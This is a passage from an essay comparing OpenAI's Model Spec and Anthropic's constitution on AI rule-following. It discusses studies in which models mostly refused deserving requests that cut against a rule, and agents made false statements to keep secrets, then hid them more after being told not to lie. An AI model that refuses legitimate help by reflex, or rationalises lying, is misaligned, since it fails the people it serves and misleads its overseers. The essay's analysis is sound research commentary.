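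The revision may have changed the balance a little. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's account of the purpose of root rules now puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on private information and breaking the law, though he says most of the key elements remain. He also mentions a new note against getting round a restriction through delegation or indirect action, which would stop a model that had to keep silent from asking a neighbour to shout for it.

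For Version C, neither the ranking nor the appeal to intent provides a way to weigh one man against people who may not be there. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants models to pursue by themselves. Models should follow the chain of command "even when some people might disagree with the result in a particular case." OpenAI's reason is that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for a very large number of people. This reasoning is close to Schauer's argument about authority.

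Anthropic's constitution, the corresponding document for its Claude models, emphasizes character and virtue, which Mowshowitz contrasts with the rules of action in the Model Spec. He thinks the latest revision has widened the difference. A decent person wouldn't need a rule about emergencies to warn a man in Version A or B, so a model with a good character presumably wouldn't either. But the governor then has to trust that the training produced the intended character. And in Version C, a kind servant who didn't know about the people in the gallery would be the most likely to shout.

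Neither document guarantees behaviour. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Model Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). In 2025, Ahmed and colleagues had each company's model judge its own answers against the company's published rules. Anthropic's model was rated compliant about 82% of the time and OpenAI's about 76%. Those models are now old, and the CPR case shows that some of the apparent failures were good answers.

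### Are the models weighing anything?

Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, offers an explanation for results like these. According to Pattison and colleagues, he argues that current training produces "shallow behavioral dispositions" without a real capacity to deliberate about norms. Such a model might have one habit of protecting secrets and another of helping people in danger. At the tunnel, it would follow whichever habit the situation triggered more strongly, whatever the reasons on each side.

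*Blind Refusal* seems to support him, because the models discussed the case against a rule and then mostly refused to help. Extra reasoning made almost no difference to GPT-5.4, which helped in 9.7% of the relevant cases with reasoning on and 9.9% with it off. But someone can see that a rule is bad in a particular case and still decide to uphold it. Raz's climber does this when she follows her guide against her own view of the ice, and nobody would call her shallow. The models also distinguished better between deserving requests and control requests when no dangerous knowledge was needed, with a gap of about 33 percentage points, compared with 9 for the others. A habit of refusing anything that looks like rule-breaking wouldn't produce that difference by itself.

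The evidence from *Trilemma* is stronger. If the agents had been weighing honesty against confidentiality, an explicit instruction never to lie should have reduced their false claims. Instead, the claims remained about as common, and the agents became less likely to acknowledge them. Their written reasoning also tended to start from the outcome they were after and work back to the conclusion that a false statement wasn't a lie. People reason this way too, so the agents may have been deliberating badly rather than not deliberating at all.

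The results from judge models partly fit Millière's account. A judge that excuses the melatonin advice merely because 56 other rules are listed alongside the relevant one isn't responding to any reason. But a judge that excuses a broken confidence because the list also includes the rule about saving lives may be doing what Ross asked of people. The verdicts alone don't show which is happening.

Millière's claim therefore looks too strong if it means that models never respond to the reasons behind a rule, since their behaviour shifts somewhat with those reasons. It is more defensible as a warning against judging a model by how well it discusses a dilemma. A governor who asked his robot in advance about the man with the lantern might get an excellent answer about the purpose of rules and still not know what the robot would do at the tunnel.
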